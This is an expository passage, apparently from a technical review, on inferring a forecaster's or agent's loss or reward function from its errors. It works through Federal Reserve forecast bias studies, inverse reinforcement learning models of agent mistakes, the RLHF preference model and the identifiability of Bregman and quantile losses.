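Elliott and colleagues first applied the method to forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made of government budget deficits in the G7 countries. Each series covered 24 to 27 years. When they assumed symmetric loss, they rejected rationality in 44 of 88 tests. When they estimated α from the data, they rejected it in 6.

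At the 5 percent level, about four of 88 tests would reject rationality by chance even if every forecast were rational, so 6 rejections is close to what rational forecasters would produce. That is a good reason to distrust the 44 original rejections, but much weaker evidence that the forecasters were rational, because a test with about 25 observations often misses real inefficiency, and leaving α free makes rejection less likely.

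Small samples also make the estimate of α imprecise. In the example with 20 positive errors out of 25, the standard error of α is √(0.2 × 0.8/25) = 0.08. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36, so the direction of the asymmetry is fairly secure, but the cost ratio could be anywhere between 1.8 and 22.

A second difficulty is that the statistical guarantees assume the forecaster's own estimates have settled close to their best values, and a forecaster with a short history to learn from can't be that accurate. Suppose outcomes vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a forecaster with symmetric loss estimates that average from 16 past years. The estimate will typically be off by about a quarter of a point. If it is a quarter of a point too high and the forecaster keeps using it, about 60 percent of the errors will be negative. An observer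 using p = 1 would infer that the forecaster treats under-prediction as 1.5 times as bad as over-prediction, when the forecaster weighs them equally. Observing this forecaster for longer would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Statisticians have proposed versions of the J-test that allow for such estimation noise, but they detect real irrationality less often.

### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

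The best-known application concerns the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States. Its staff prepare forecasts, known as the Greenbook, before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The Fed releases them about five years later. Earlier economists had found the Greenbook's inflation forecasts unbiased in data up to 1991. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, showed that two opposite biases had cancelled out. The staff mostly under-predicted inflation until 1979 and mostly over-predicted it afterwards, by about half a percentage point. The change coincided with Paul Volcker's appointment in August 1979 as Fed chairman, who set out to end the high inflation of the 1970s.

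Capistrán Carmona also found that after 1979 the staff could have improved their short-range forecasts by using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of private economists. For the current quarter, the best combination was roughly a simple average of the two forecasts. This result is odd if the Fed wanted only accuracy. The staff could hardly have overlooked a published survey, and a large literature, discussed in a 2026 Dallas Fed article, argues that they have information private forecasters lack.

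His explanation is that the Fed was cautious. In his model, a central bank that dislikes high and low inflation equally sets the interest rate so that the inflation it expects equals its target. A bank that fears high inflation more than low inflation sets the rate higher, so that expected inflation is below the target by a safety margin. Its forecast adds that margin to expected inflation and therefore equals the target, so inflation is below the forecast on average. Before 1979, on this account, the Fed feared low inflation more and kept expected inflation above the target.

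He then applied the method of Elliott and colleagues with p = 2:

| | Observations | α | Standard error | Cost of under-prediction relative to over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Volcker | 41 | 0.25 | 0.11 | one third |
| From Volcker to 1998 | 76 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4 times |

The later estimate is reasonably precise, with a 95 percent interval for the cost ratio of about 2.4 to 8.8. For the earlier period the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, so the data support the direction of the asymmetry but leave its size very uncertain. Capistrán Carmona had to drop the longer forecasts from that period because including them all would have left only 16 observations.

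If the bias was a safety margin, it should widen when inflation is harder to predict. Capistrán Carmona measured that difficulty by the spread of opinion among the surveyed forecasters, and found that the Fed's over-predictions were related to the spread at every forecast horizon. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the relation implied an α of 0.76, close to the main estimate. But his regression has no constant term and the spread is always positive, so a fixed over-prediction of half a point that ignored uncertainty would also have produced a significant relation.

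The J-tests are more demanding. He added past errors, the survey's median forecast and the spread of opinion as instruments, one at a time, and could not reject rationality in any of the tests for the period from Volcker onward. The estimates of α stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 across the tests. But he had to leave out the forecasts for the current quarter because they implied a different α from the others.

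He simulated irrational forecasts to find out whether the J-test could have detected them. With 100 observations, the test had no power against strongly asymmetric forecasters whose misuse of information pushed their forecasts in the same direction as their asymmetry. With 500 observations, it detected them. The Fed sample has 76 observations and a strong asymmetry. He hoped to avoid the problem by trying several instruments, but passing the test under these conditions doesn't rule out that part of the bias was a mistake.

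### Caution or surprise?

The main rival explanation is that the Fed was still learning how the economy worked. In the 1960s and 1970s it thought unemployment could fall further than it really could before inflation rose, so it under-predicted inflation. In the 1990s productivity grew faster than early data showed, and the Fed expected a rise in inflation that never came. A forecaster with symmetric loss could have made both errors.

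Capistrán Carmona replies that learning can't explain why the bias suddenly changed sign in 1979 or why it then lasted almost twenty years. Someone estimating a fixed average from a growing record would soon converge on it, and the bias would fade. He also found almost no correlation between successive errors within each period, whereas a slow learner's successive errors should be correlated. His first argument works against a forecaster who is learning a fixed quantity, but it is weaker if the economy keeps changing, because a forecaster who adjusts slowly will over-predict for as long as inflation keeps falling.

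Private forecasters made the same kind of error. *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* (Patton and Timmermann, 2005) found that the median inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was too high by an average of 0.35 points over the 84 quarters from 1983 to 2003. Private forecasters have no inflation target to protect, though they may have asymmetric loss functions of their own. The paper found no sign of correlation in their errors, which fits a deliberate and constant margin. Still, when the Fed and outside economists are wrong in the same direction over much of the same period, it's natural to suspect that inflation surprised them all.

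The other weak point is the period studied. In *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) split the years after Volcker's appointment at January 1984, when inflation had come down and the Great Moderation, a long period of unusual economic stability, began. They found no asymmetry in the loss from inflation errors from that date on. They conclude that the earlier result came mostly from the disinflation of 1979 to 1983, when inflation may simply have fallen faster than the staff expected.

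The two studies are not directly comparable. Capistrán Carmona used forecasts one to four quarters ahead and an early release of the inflation figures, since the forecaster could not have known later revisions. Caunedo and colleagues used forecasts one quarter ahead and the latest revisions, which they considered closer to the truth. Their estimate for inflation changed sign but stayed near zero when they used first-release figures. The Fed's tendency to over-predict also continued into the 1990s in Capistrán Carmona's data, so the disinflation can't fully explain it. Even so, the four-to-one ratio now looks more like an average over a period that began very unusually than a lasting preference of the Fed.

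### When the cost depends on more than one error

In the family of loss functions that Elliott and colleagues use, the loss depends only on the forecast error. Patton and Timmermann let the loss also depend on the outcome, so that, for example, over-predicting growth can be worse in a recession than in a boom. They approximate the slope of the loss function with connected straight segments whose steepness varies with the outcome, then estimate the segments and apply a J-test as before.

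*Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* (Patton and Timmermann, 2007) applied this approach to the Fed's forecasts of output growth. It rejected optimality when it assumed that the loss depended only on the error, but could not reject it after allowing a larger loss for over-predictions of growth than for under-predictions, particularly when growth was low. This seems a plausible preference for a central bank, since an unexpected shortfall in growth is worse when the economy is already weak. But a more flexible loss function makes it easier for any set of forecasts to pass the test. If a forecaster relied on a model that worked badly in recessions, the errors would also depend on the level of growth, and a sufficiently flexible loss function could make that fault look like a preference.

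Patton and Timmermann also describe tests that avoid estimating the loss. Suppose the average and spread of the outcome change over time but the rest of its distribution keeps the same shape, and the loss from an error depends only on the error and scales regularly with its size. For any such loss, the best forecast is the same quantile of the outcome's distribution in every period. An observer who doesn't know which quantile the forecaster chose can check whether anything known in advance predicts on which side of the forecast the outcome will fall. If something does, the forecaster failed to use that information fully, however asymmetric the loss. These tests require weaker assumptions about the loss than estimating it does, but stronger assumptions about the economy.

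Caunedo and colleagues take a different step and let errors in several variables interact. For two variables, such as inflation and growth, the loss is

L = e₁² + e₂² + (τ₁e₁ + τ₂e₂)·√(e₁² + e₂²)

The numbers τ₁ and τ₂ measure the asymmetry in each variable. Zero means symmetry, a positive value means that under-prediction brings a larger loss than over-prediction, and a negative value means the reverse. With a single variable, the formula reduces to the earlier one for p = 2, where α = (1 + τ)/2.

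The loss added by an inflation error can depend on the growth error. Suppose the inflation error e₁ has τ₁ = 0 and the growth error e₂ has τ₂ = −0.5. If growth comes out 1 point below the forecast, the loss is 1.5 with no inflation error and about 2.71 with an inflation error of 1 point. If growth comes out 1 point above the forecast, the loss is 0.5 without the inflation error and about 1.29 with it. The same inflation error therefore adds about 1.21 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. When errors in the two variables tend to occur together, a biased inflation forecast can be the best one even though the loss treats inflation errors in either direction alike. An observer who looked only at inflation would wrongly infer that the loss treats them differently.

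The Fed's unemployment forecasts show that this matters in practice. Analysed alone, in data from 1967 to 2011, they imply a clear preference for over-predicting unemployment. Analysed together with inflation and growth, they imply an almost symmetric loss. For inflation and growth, Caunedo and colleagues found that the asymmetries changed places over time:

| | Before Volcker | From 1984 |
|---|---|---|
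| Inflation | Over-prediction costs more | Symmetric |
| Output growth | Symmetric | Over-prediction costs more |

They take this to mean that the Fed at first wanted to avoid both over-predicting and under-predicting growth, and later wanted the same for inflation. The result for growth agrees with Patton and Timmermann's. It also resembles Elliott and colleagues' finding that private forecasters' growth forecasts could be explained as rational if over-prediction carried a larger loss than under-prediction. As with inflation, because private forecasters share the pattern, it is weak evidence of anything peculiar to a central bank.

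### Whose loss is it?

The Fed's staff write the Greenbook before the committee meets, and Caunedo and colleagues note that its forecasts don't necessarily reflect the committee's views. An estimated α might therefore describe the policymakers' preferences or the staff's own incentives. A staff economist may be more embarrassed by missing a rise in inflation than by warning of one that never happens, whatever the chairman thinks about inflation. Capistrán Carmona's interpretation also requires the staff forecast to equal the committee's target, which the Fed did not announce in the years he studied.

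The forecasts also assume a particular path for interest rates. Suppose the staff forecast 4 percent inflation if rates stay where they are, the committee responds by raising them, and inflation comes out at 3 percent. This counts as an over-prediction of 1 point, although the forecast may have been exactly right for unchanged rates. If the committee tends to act when forecasts are high, such errors accumulate on one side, and the method produces an estimate of asymmetric loss. Caunedo and colleagues preferred forecasts one quarter ahead partly to limit this problem, since interest rates have little time to affect inflation within a quarter. The effect is probably larger at a horizon of a year, which Capistrán Carmona considered the most informative about the Fed's preferences.

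The policymakers' own projections would be a more direct source. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) compares such projections made about three years ahead with later ones made about one year ahead. These projections avoid the staff problem, but each figure is the midpoint of a range that covers most of the committee's members, so it may not be any one member's forecast. There is also only one outcome a year to compare it with. The median of a survey has a similar drawback, as Patton and Timmermann acknowledge, because testing it means testing a "representative forecaster" who may not exist.

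Policymakers may also bias their forecasts for reasons that no value of α describes. Caunedo and colleagues cite the economists Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent, who argue that committee members unsure which model of the economy is right may deliberately forecast a bad case, so that policy holds up if it comes true. A forecaster who doubts the model and forecasts the worst case could predict too much inflation, but so could one who accepts the model and has asymmetric loss, disliking one kind of error more than the other.

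### Inferring preferences from policy and from words

Other economists bypass forecasts and start from what policymakers do. If a central bank has announced an inflation target, its misses are public, and the economist Francisco Ruge-Murcia used them to test for asymmetric preferences in 21 OECD countries. His loss function, called linex, rises roughly exponentially on one side of the target and roughly in a straight line on the other. If inflation is normally distributed, the bank's best policy satisfies

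average inflation = target − (φ/2) × variance of inflation

where φ measures the asymmetry and is positive if the bank fears high inflation more. With φ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the bank aims half a point below its target. If the standard deviation doubles, it aims 2 points below.

According to Capistrán Carmona, Ruge-Murcia found asymmetric preferences in Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but could not reject symmetry for the other countries, including the United States. Capistrán Carmona objects that this may reflect the assumption of normally distributed inflation or the model's approximations. His own estimates don't assume normality, but they rely on the staff's forecasts as a substitute for a target that the Fed had not announced, so neither result refutes the other.

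Paolo Surico inferred the Fed's loss function from interest rates in *The Fed's Monetary Policy Rule and U.S. Inflation* (2007). A central bank with a symmetric squared loss and a linear model of the economy should change the interest rate in proportion to the gaps in inflation and output. If its loss is asymmetric, the best rule also includes the squares of those gaps, so that a shortfall in output moves the rate more than an equal excess does. Surico found that the Fed reacted more strongly to contractions than to expansions before 1979, but not afterwards. Interest rates have an advantage over the Greenbook because they reflect the committee's decisions rather than the staff's. However, the observer needs a model of how interest rates affect the economy, because a bank with symmetric preferences would also set rates asymmetrically if the economy itself responded asymmetrically.

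Economists have also estimated the loss function from what policymakers say. In *Taking the Fed at Its Word* (2022), Adam Shapiro and Daniel Wilson measured how negative the language was in transcripts of the committee's meetings and treated it as a direct measure of the loss. They then estimated which economic conditions made the language more negative. This method doesn't require a model of the economy or the assumption that the committee chose the best policy. It does assume that members sound more negative when their loss is higher, and for the same reasons. That assumption might fail when a member is trying to win an argument.

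Shapiro and Wilson inferred from meetings between 2000 and 2013 that the committee preferred inflation of about 1.5 percent, below the 2 percent that the Fed adopted as its official target in 2012. The difference affects every method that starts from a target. If inflation averages 1.5 percent, an observer who assumes a 2 percent target will see a half-point safety margin and conclude that the bank fears high inflation more than low inflation, while an observer who assumes a 1.5 percent target will see no margin and no asymmetry. Under Ruge-Murcia's formula, average inflation alone can't show which observer is right. They would need to check whether the average fell further in periods when inflation was more volatile.

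## How does inverse reinforcement learning treat an agent's mistakes?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a mistake is an action that was worse, by the agent's own reward function, than another action it could have taken. A classifier's false alarm may have been the right decision at the time, but a mistake in this sense can't have been. Even a robot that knows exactly where everything is can make one by taking the worse of two routes. To learn from such mistakes, an observer needs a decision model that predicts how often the agent makes them.

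### Agents that act over many steps

Researchers usually describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (such as the robot's possible positions), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

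The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. To compare single actions, researchers use the quantity

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

for taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q in every state. A step that looks bad in isolation, such as moving away from a charger to get around a wall, may therefore be no mistake at all.

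Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell proposed the reverse problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes it as determining which reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for this problem in 2000.

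### An agent that never errs

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was optimal, so the Q-value of each observed action must be at least as high as that of every alternative. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that gave the observed actions much higher Q-values than the next-best actions, and among those, simple ones.

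Suppose a robot can reach its charger in 4 steps over a carpet or in 6 steps around it. Each step carries a penalty of 1, crossing the carpet adds an unknown penalty k, and there is no discounting. The total penalty is 4 + k for the short route and 6 for the long route, so an optimal robot always goes around if k is above 2 and always crosses if k is below 2.

Now suppose the robot takes the long route on 80 percent of its trips. Each trip over the carpet rules out every penalty above 2, and each trip around it rules out every penalty below 2. That leaves only a penalty of exactly 2, which would make the robot indifferent between the routes even though it takes the long one four times as often. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods often have this kind of problem, because real behaviour is imperfect and there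 may be no single reward function that makes it both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

One remedy is to loosen the inequalities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator a number ε, the maximum amount by which its average reward can fall short of the best possible. Suppose the robot loses at most half a step per trip on average. If k is above 2, it loses k − 2 on a fifth of its trips, so 0.2(k − 2) ≤ 0.5. If k is below 2, it loses 2 − k on the other four fifths, so 0.8(2 − k) ≤ 0.5. The penalty k must therefore lie between about 1.4 and 4.5.

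Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, which can only narrow the range of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to that policy. However, someone has to supply the bounds, and a bound that is too tight excludes the true reward.

### An agent that makes costly mistakes less often

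The most common decision model assumes that the agent can make any mistake but makes expensive ones less often than cheap ones. Its formula, known as the softmax or Boltzmann model, is

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The number β sets how sharply the agent distinguishes good actions from bad ones. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy.

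For the robot's two routes, the formula gives

P(long) / P(short) = exp(β(k − 2))

The robot takes the long route four times as often as the short one. With β = 1, this means k − 2 = ln 4, so the carpet penalty is 2 + ln 4, or about 3.4 steps. Other frequencies imply other penalties:

| Trips by the long route | Implied carpet penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 95% | 4.9 |
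| 99% | 6.6 |
| 100% | No upper limit |

The observer can estimate the size of the penalty from the robot's "mistakes", its trips over the carpet. If the robot had gone around every time, the observer would know only that the penalty was large. After 100 detours in a row, any penalty below about 5.5 would be hard to believe, since it would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. But penalties of 10 and 1,000 would fit almost equally well. To measure the penalty of a robot that never errs, the observer would have to lengthen the detour until the robot switched to the carpet, much as an observer of yes-or-no decisions looks for the threshold.

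With 100 trips, sampling error alone gives the estimate of 3.4 a range of about 3 to 4. The estimate also depends on setting β to 1, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require their designers to choose β by hand.

The same effect can be much stronger than in the carpet example. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some problems with one state and two actions, an optimal agent behaves identically under every candidate reward function, while a softmax agent's choice probabilities are different under each. An observer who knows β and has seen enough choices can therefore identify which candidate the softmax agent has, but the optimal agent's choices give no information about its reward function.

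### Maximum entropy and whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula without starting from a theory of how agents err. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature values in the demonstrations. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond those averages. When each action has only one possible outcome, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward.

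The algorithm adjusts the weights until the feature counts the model predicts match the demonstrated ones. The carpet robot averages 0.2 crossings per trip. With the step cost fixed at 1, the model predicts the same average when the penalty is 3.4.

The maximum-entropy model differs from applying softmax at each junction. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver who chooses by softmax at each junction takes the separate road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a probability of one third. An observer who uses the junction model can therefore mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference.

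Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the road network by over 300,000 road segments, estimated the drivers' shared preferences from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. The predicted and actual routes shared this much of their distance on average:

| Method | Distance matched |
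|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain over the junction model is small. The test measures how well the weights predict routes, which is weaker evidence that they describe what the drivers care about.

When actions have uncertain results, weighting whole paths creates a new problem. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0 or toss a coin for +2 or −2. The two options are worth the same on average. But Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for uncertain outcomes weights each action by the average exponential of its reward, which is 1 for the sure option and about 3.8 for the coin toss. If the agent chose each option half the time, an observer using this approximation would wrongly infer that it disliked the coin toss.

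*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the usual correction, which counts the randomness in the agent's choices but not in the outcomes of those choices. The corrected model describes an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus gives every possible action some probability, so no single mistake can rule out a reward function.

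### Bayesian inference over rewards

The methods described so far, apart from the one that loosens the inequalities, return a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead calculate how probable each candidate is. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour.
2. Calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that the agent would have behaved as it did if that candidate were its reward. They use the softmax formula and multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions.
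3. Multiply prior and likelihood, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior over rewards.

For the carpet robot, suppose the penalty is 1, 3 or 5 with equal prior probability, and β is 1:

| Candidate penalty | Chance of the long route | Posterior after 8 long and 2 short trips | Posterior after 10 long trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 73% | 79.3% | 6.6% |
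| 5 | 95% | 20.5% | 93.4% |

After eight long and two short trips, the average penalty under the posterior is 3.4. After ten long trips, nearly all the probability is on the highest candidate, and if the list had included a penalty of 10, the probability would have shifted toward it. When the data contain no mistakes, the prior determines how large the inferred penalty can be.

The prior can also express what the observer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior that favours rewards near zero, for tasks where most states probably don't matter, and another with peaks at low and high values, for tasks where a few states are goals. They show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own, in which the agent is optimal, the observer knows its whole policy, the prior favours rewards near zero, and the method returns the most probable reward function.

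A realistic problem has far too many candidate reward functions to list in a table. The PolicyWalk algorithm moves through them at random, comparing the posterior probability of each new candidate with that of the current one. It therefore spends more time on probable rewards. Each comparison requires the agent's best policy under the new reward, which takes a lot of computation to find. PolicyWalk reduces this work by adjusting the previous policy, since a small change in reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer still considered Bayesian IRL hard to scale, and researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since extended this kind of sampling to continuous states, with much simpler computations at each step.

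Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that had not quite finished learning or that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But they assume that the agent follows a fixed policy and isn't experimenting. An agent that is still learning may take a bad action because it is wrong about the action's value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that softmax models imperfect optimization, not learning, and adds a separate assumption that the agent's reward estimates approach the truth over time.

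### An agent with a systematic bias

The softmax model can also be wrong about an agent that has finished learning. Suppose the robot's camera misses the carpet on one trip in five. The robot then crosses on those trips and goes around on the rest, whether the penalty is 3 or 300. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers a penalty of 3.4 in both cases, because the observer treats each failure to see the carpet as evidence about the size of the penalty.

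People have systematic biases too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every deviation as random noise will predict the smoking accurately and infer that the person prefers to smoke.

Inverse reinforcement learning can account for an agent's biases by including them in its model of how the agent decides. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward delayed by d days might be worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, then changes its mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

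In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their model, which does, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. They also showed 120 people similar paths, along with earlier trips to the café, and these participants too rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanations.

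However, a richer decision model allows more explanations of the same behavior. In another example, an agent takes a long route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. Evans and colleagues estimate preferences, beliefs and biases together, and the posterior can spread over several combinations that explain the path about equally well.

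Chan, Critch and Dragan compared eight kinds of irrationality in simulations, where they knew the true reward. They modelled each as a change to how the agent calculates value, such as exaggerating the chance of good outcomes or ignoring rewards beyond a few steps. When the observer knew the exact bias, seven of the eight, at some strength, made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did.

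A driving experiment shows that limited planning can reveal more about a driver's reward. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough, and merged otherwise. Their behaviour gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four possibilities to two.

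The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong decision model. When Chan, Critch and Dragan interpreted biased agents as softmax agents, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one case, a short-sighted agent walked to a small nearby reward because it hadn't looked far enough ahead to find a larger one. The softmax observer concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the larger one. Observers that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better. These results come from simulations, so they don't show how well an observer would identify the biases of real people.

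Other researchers keep softmax but apply it separately to different parts of the decision. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out, which distinguishes a robot that picks the wrong route from one that picks the right route but drifts onto the carpet. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own β, because a person giving a demonstration may attend closely to speed but overlook the carpet. The robot can then request a new demonstration that focuses on the neglected features.

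### Learning from failed and ranked attempts

An observer can learn more from a failed attempt if it is labeled as a failure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson note that people produce many failures when they learn by trial and error, and that failing on purpose is sometimes easier than succeeding. Their version of maximum-entropy IRL looks for a policy whose feature counts match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). In simulations and on a real robot, their method learned faster and generalized better than the standard one, especially when there were few successes.

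*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses failures as constraints on the reward within the Bayesian approach. *TW-CRL* (2025) treats the final state of every failed attempt as a trap to avoid. This rule is convenient, but the final state may not be the one that caused the failure. For example, a robot that takes a wrong turn early and runs out of battery in a harmless corridor would learn to avoid the corridor.

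Ranking demonstrations gives more information than dividing them into successes and failures. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) object that standard IRL looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, and so tends to reproduce their faults. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain any difference, so a single pair of unequal demonstrations rules it out.

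The tests of T-REX used video games and simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. For the robots, the demonstrations came from early stages of another program's training and were ranked by their true scores. Programs trained on the inferred reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked when the rankings contained many errors, and when a learner's attempts were ranked only by the order in which it had produced them.

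Kim and colleagues reply that the theory behind such methods guarantees better performance, but not that they recover the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. Rankings also don't help when two demonstrators are equally good overall but are good at different tasks.

### From actions to pairs of outputs

T-REX uses the softmax formula in its simplest form. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two options A and B, with rewards r_A and r_B. There are no later steps, so each option's Q is just its reward, and the formula becomes

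P(A over B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. The algorithm compares short stretches of behaviour, scoring each by the total reward of its states. It adjusts the reward function to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

The options can also be two answers from a language model, with a person choosing the better one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward estimated from people's comparisons.

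The arithmetic is the same as in the carpet example. If people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time and β is 1, A's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. If they always prefer A, the comparisons show that A is better but put no upper limit on the difference. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the comparisons can reveal only the difference between them.

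With three or more answers, an observer can check the decision model. If people prefer A to B four times as often as the reverse, and B to C by the same ratio, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C sixteen times as often as the reverse, or 94 percent of the time. If the true rate is only 85 percent, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons with a single β.

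## When do different objectives produce the same errors?

Two objectives are observationally equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in every situation an observer can see. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because both predict it equally well. An objective is identifiable if enough data would single it out, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour, such as whether costs are in dollars or cents.

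To isolate this problem, suppose that the system minimizes some loss or maximizes some reward, and that the observer knows what information the system had and has unlimited data. Uncertainty about the system's ability would add to any ambiguity that remains.

### Losses that share a best forecast

Suppose a quantity will be 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who minimizes squared error forecasts the mean, which is 6. A forecaster who minimizes absolute error forecasts the median, which is 10. A third forecaster has the loss

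L(a, y) = y³ − a³ − 3a²(y − a)

where a is the forecast and y the outcome. The expected loss is 600 − 18a² + 2a³, and its slope is 6a(a − 6). It falls until a = 6 and rises afterwards, so this forecaster also forecasts 6. Yet the third forecaster's loss from forecasting 10 when the truth is 0 is 2,000, twice the loss from the opposite mistake. Under squared error the two mistakes are equally bad.

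The cubic loss belongs to a large family called Bregman losses:

L(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

Here φ can be any smooth, strictly convex function, and φ(y) = y² gives squared error. The slope of the expected loss is φ″(a) × (a − mean), and since φ″ is positive, the slope is zero only at the mean. The mean therefore minimizes the expected value of every Bregman loss, even though these losses can penalize individual errors differently.

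The α-quantile, the value that the outcome falls below with probability α, minimizes the expected loss for a whole family of losses, the generalized piecewise linear losses. For an outcome y and a prediction a, the loss is α[ψ(y) − ψ(a)] for an under-prediction and (1 − α)[ψ(a) − ψ(y)] for an over-prediction, where ψ is any continuous increasing function. The choice of ψ doesn't change the best prediction, because ψ changes the spacing between outcomes but not their order, and a quantile depends only on the order.

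### What restricted choices reveal

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, show that an observer can separate the Bregman losses by limiting the forecaster to values that can actually occur. In the example, this rules out 6 and leaves 0 and 10. The expected losses are:

| Loss | Forecast 0 | Forecast 6 | Forecast 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
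| Squared error | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Cubic Bregman loss | 600 | 384 | 800 |
| Absolute error | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Absolute difference of cubes | 600 | 556.8 | 400 |

Minimizing squared error now means forecasting 10, while minimizing the cubic loss means forecasting 0. The restriction has turned the forecast into a yes-or-no decision that depends on whether the probability of 10 exceeds a threshold. That probability is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 1/2 for squared error but below the threshold of 2/3 for the cubic loss. Lieli and colleagues prove that varied restrictions of this kind can distinguish any two Bregman losses unless one is a multiple of the other. Some professional forecasters already work under such a restriction, such as stock analysts who must choose between recommending buying, holding or selling.

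The last two rows belong to the piecewise linear family, with α = 0.5, and the best forecast under both is still 10. Restricting forecasts to values that can occur never lets us tell apart losses that share an α, because at least one α-quantile is always such a value and the forecaster can still choose it.

### Why most losses are recoverable in principle

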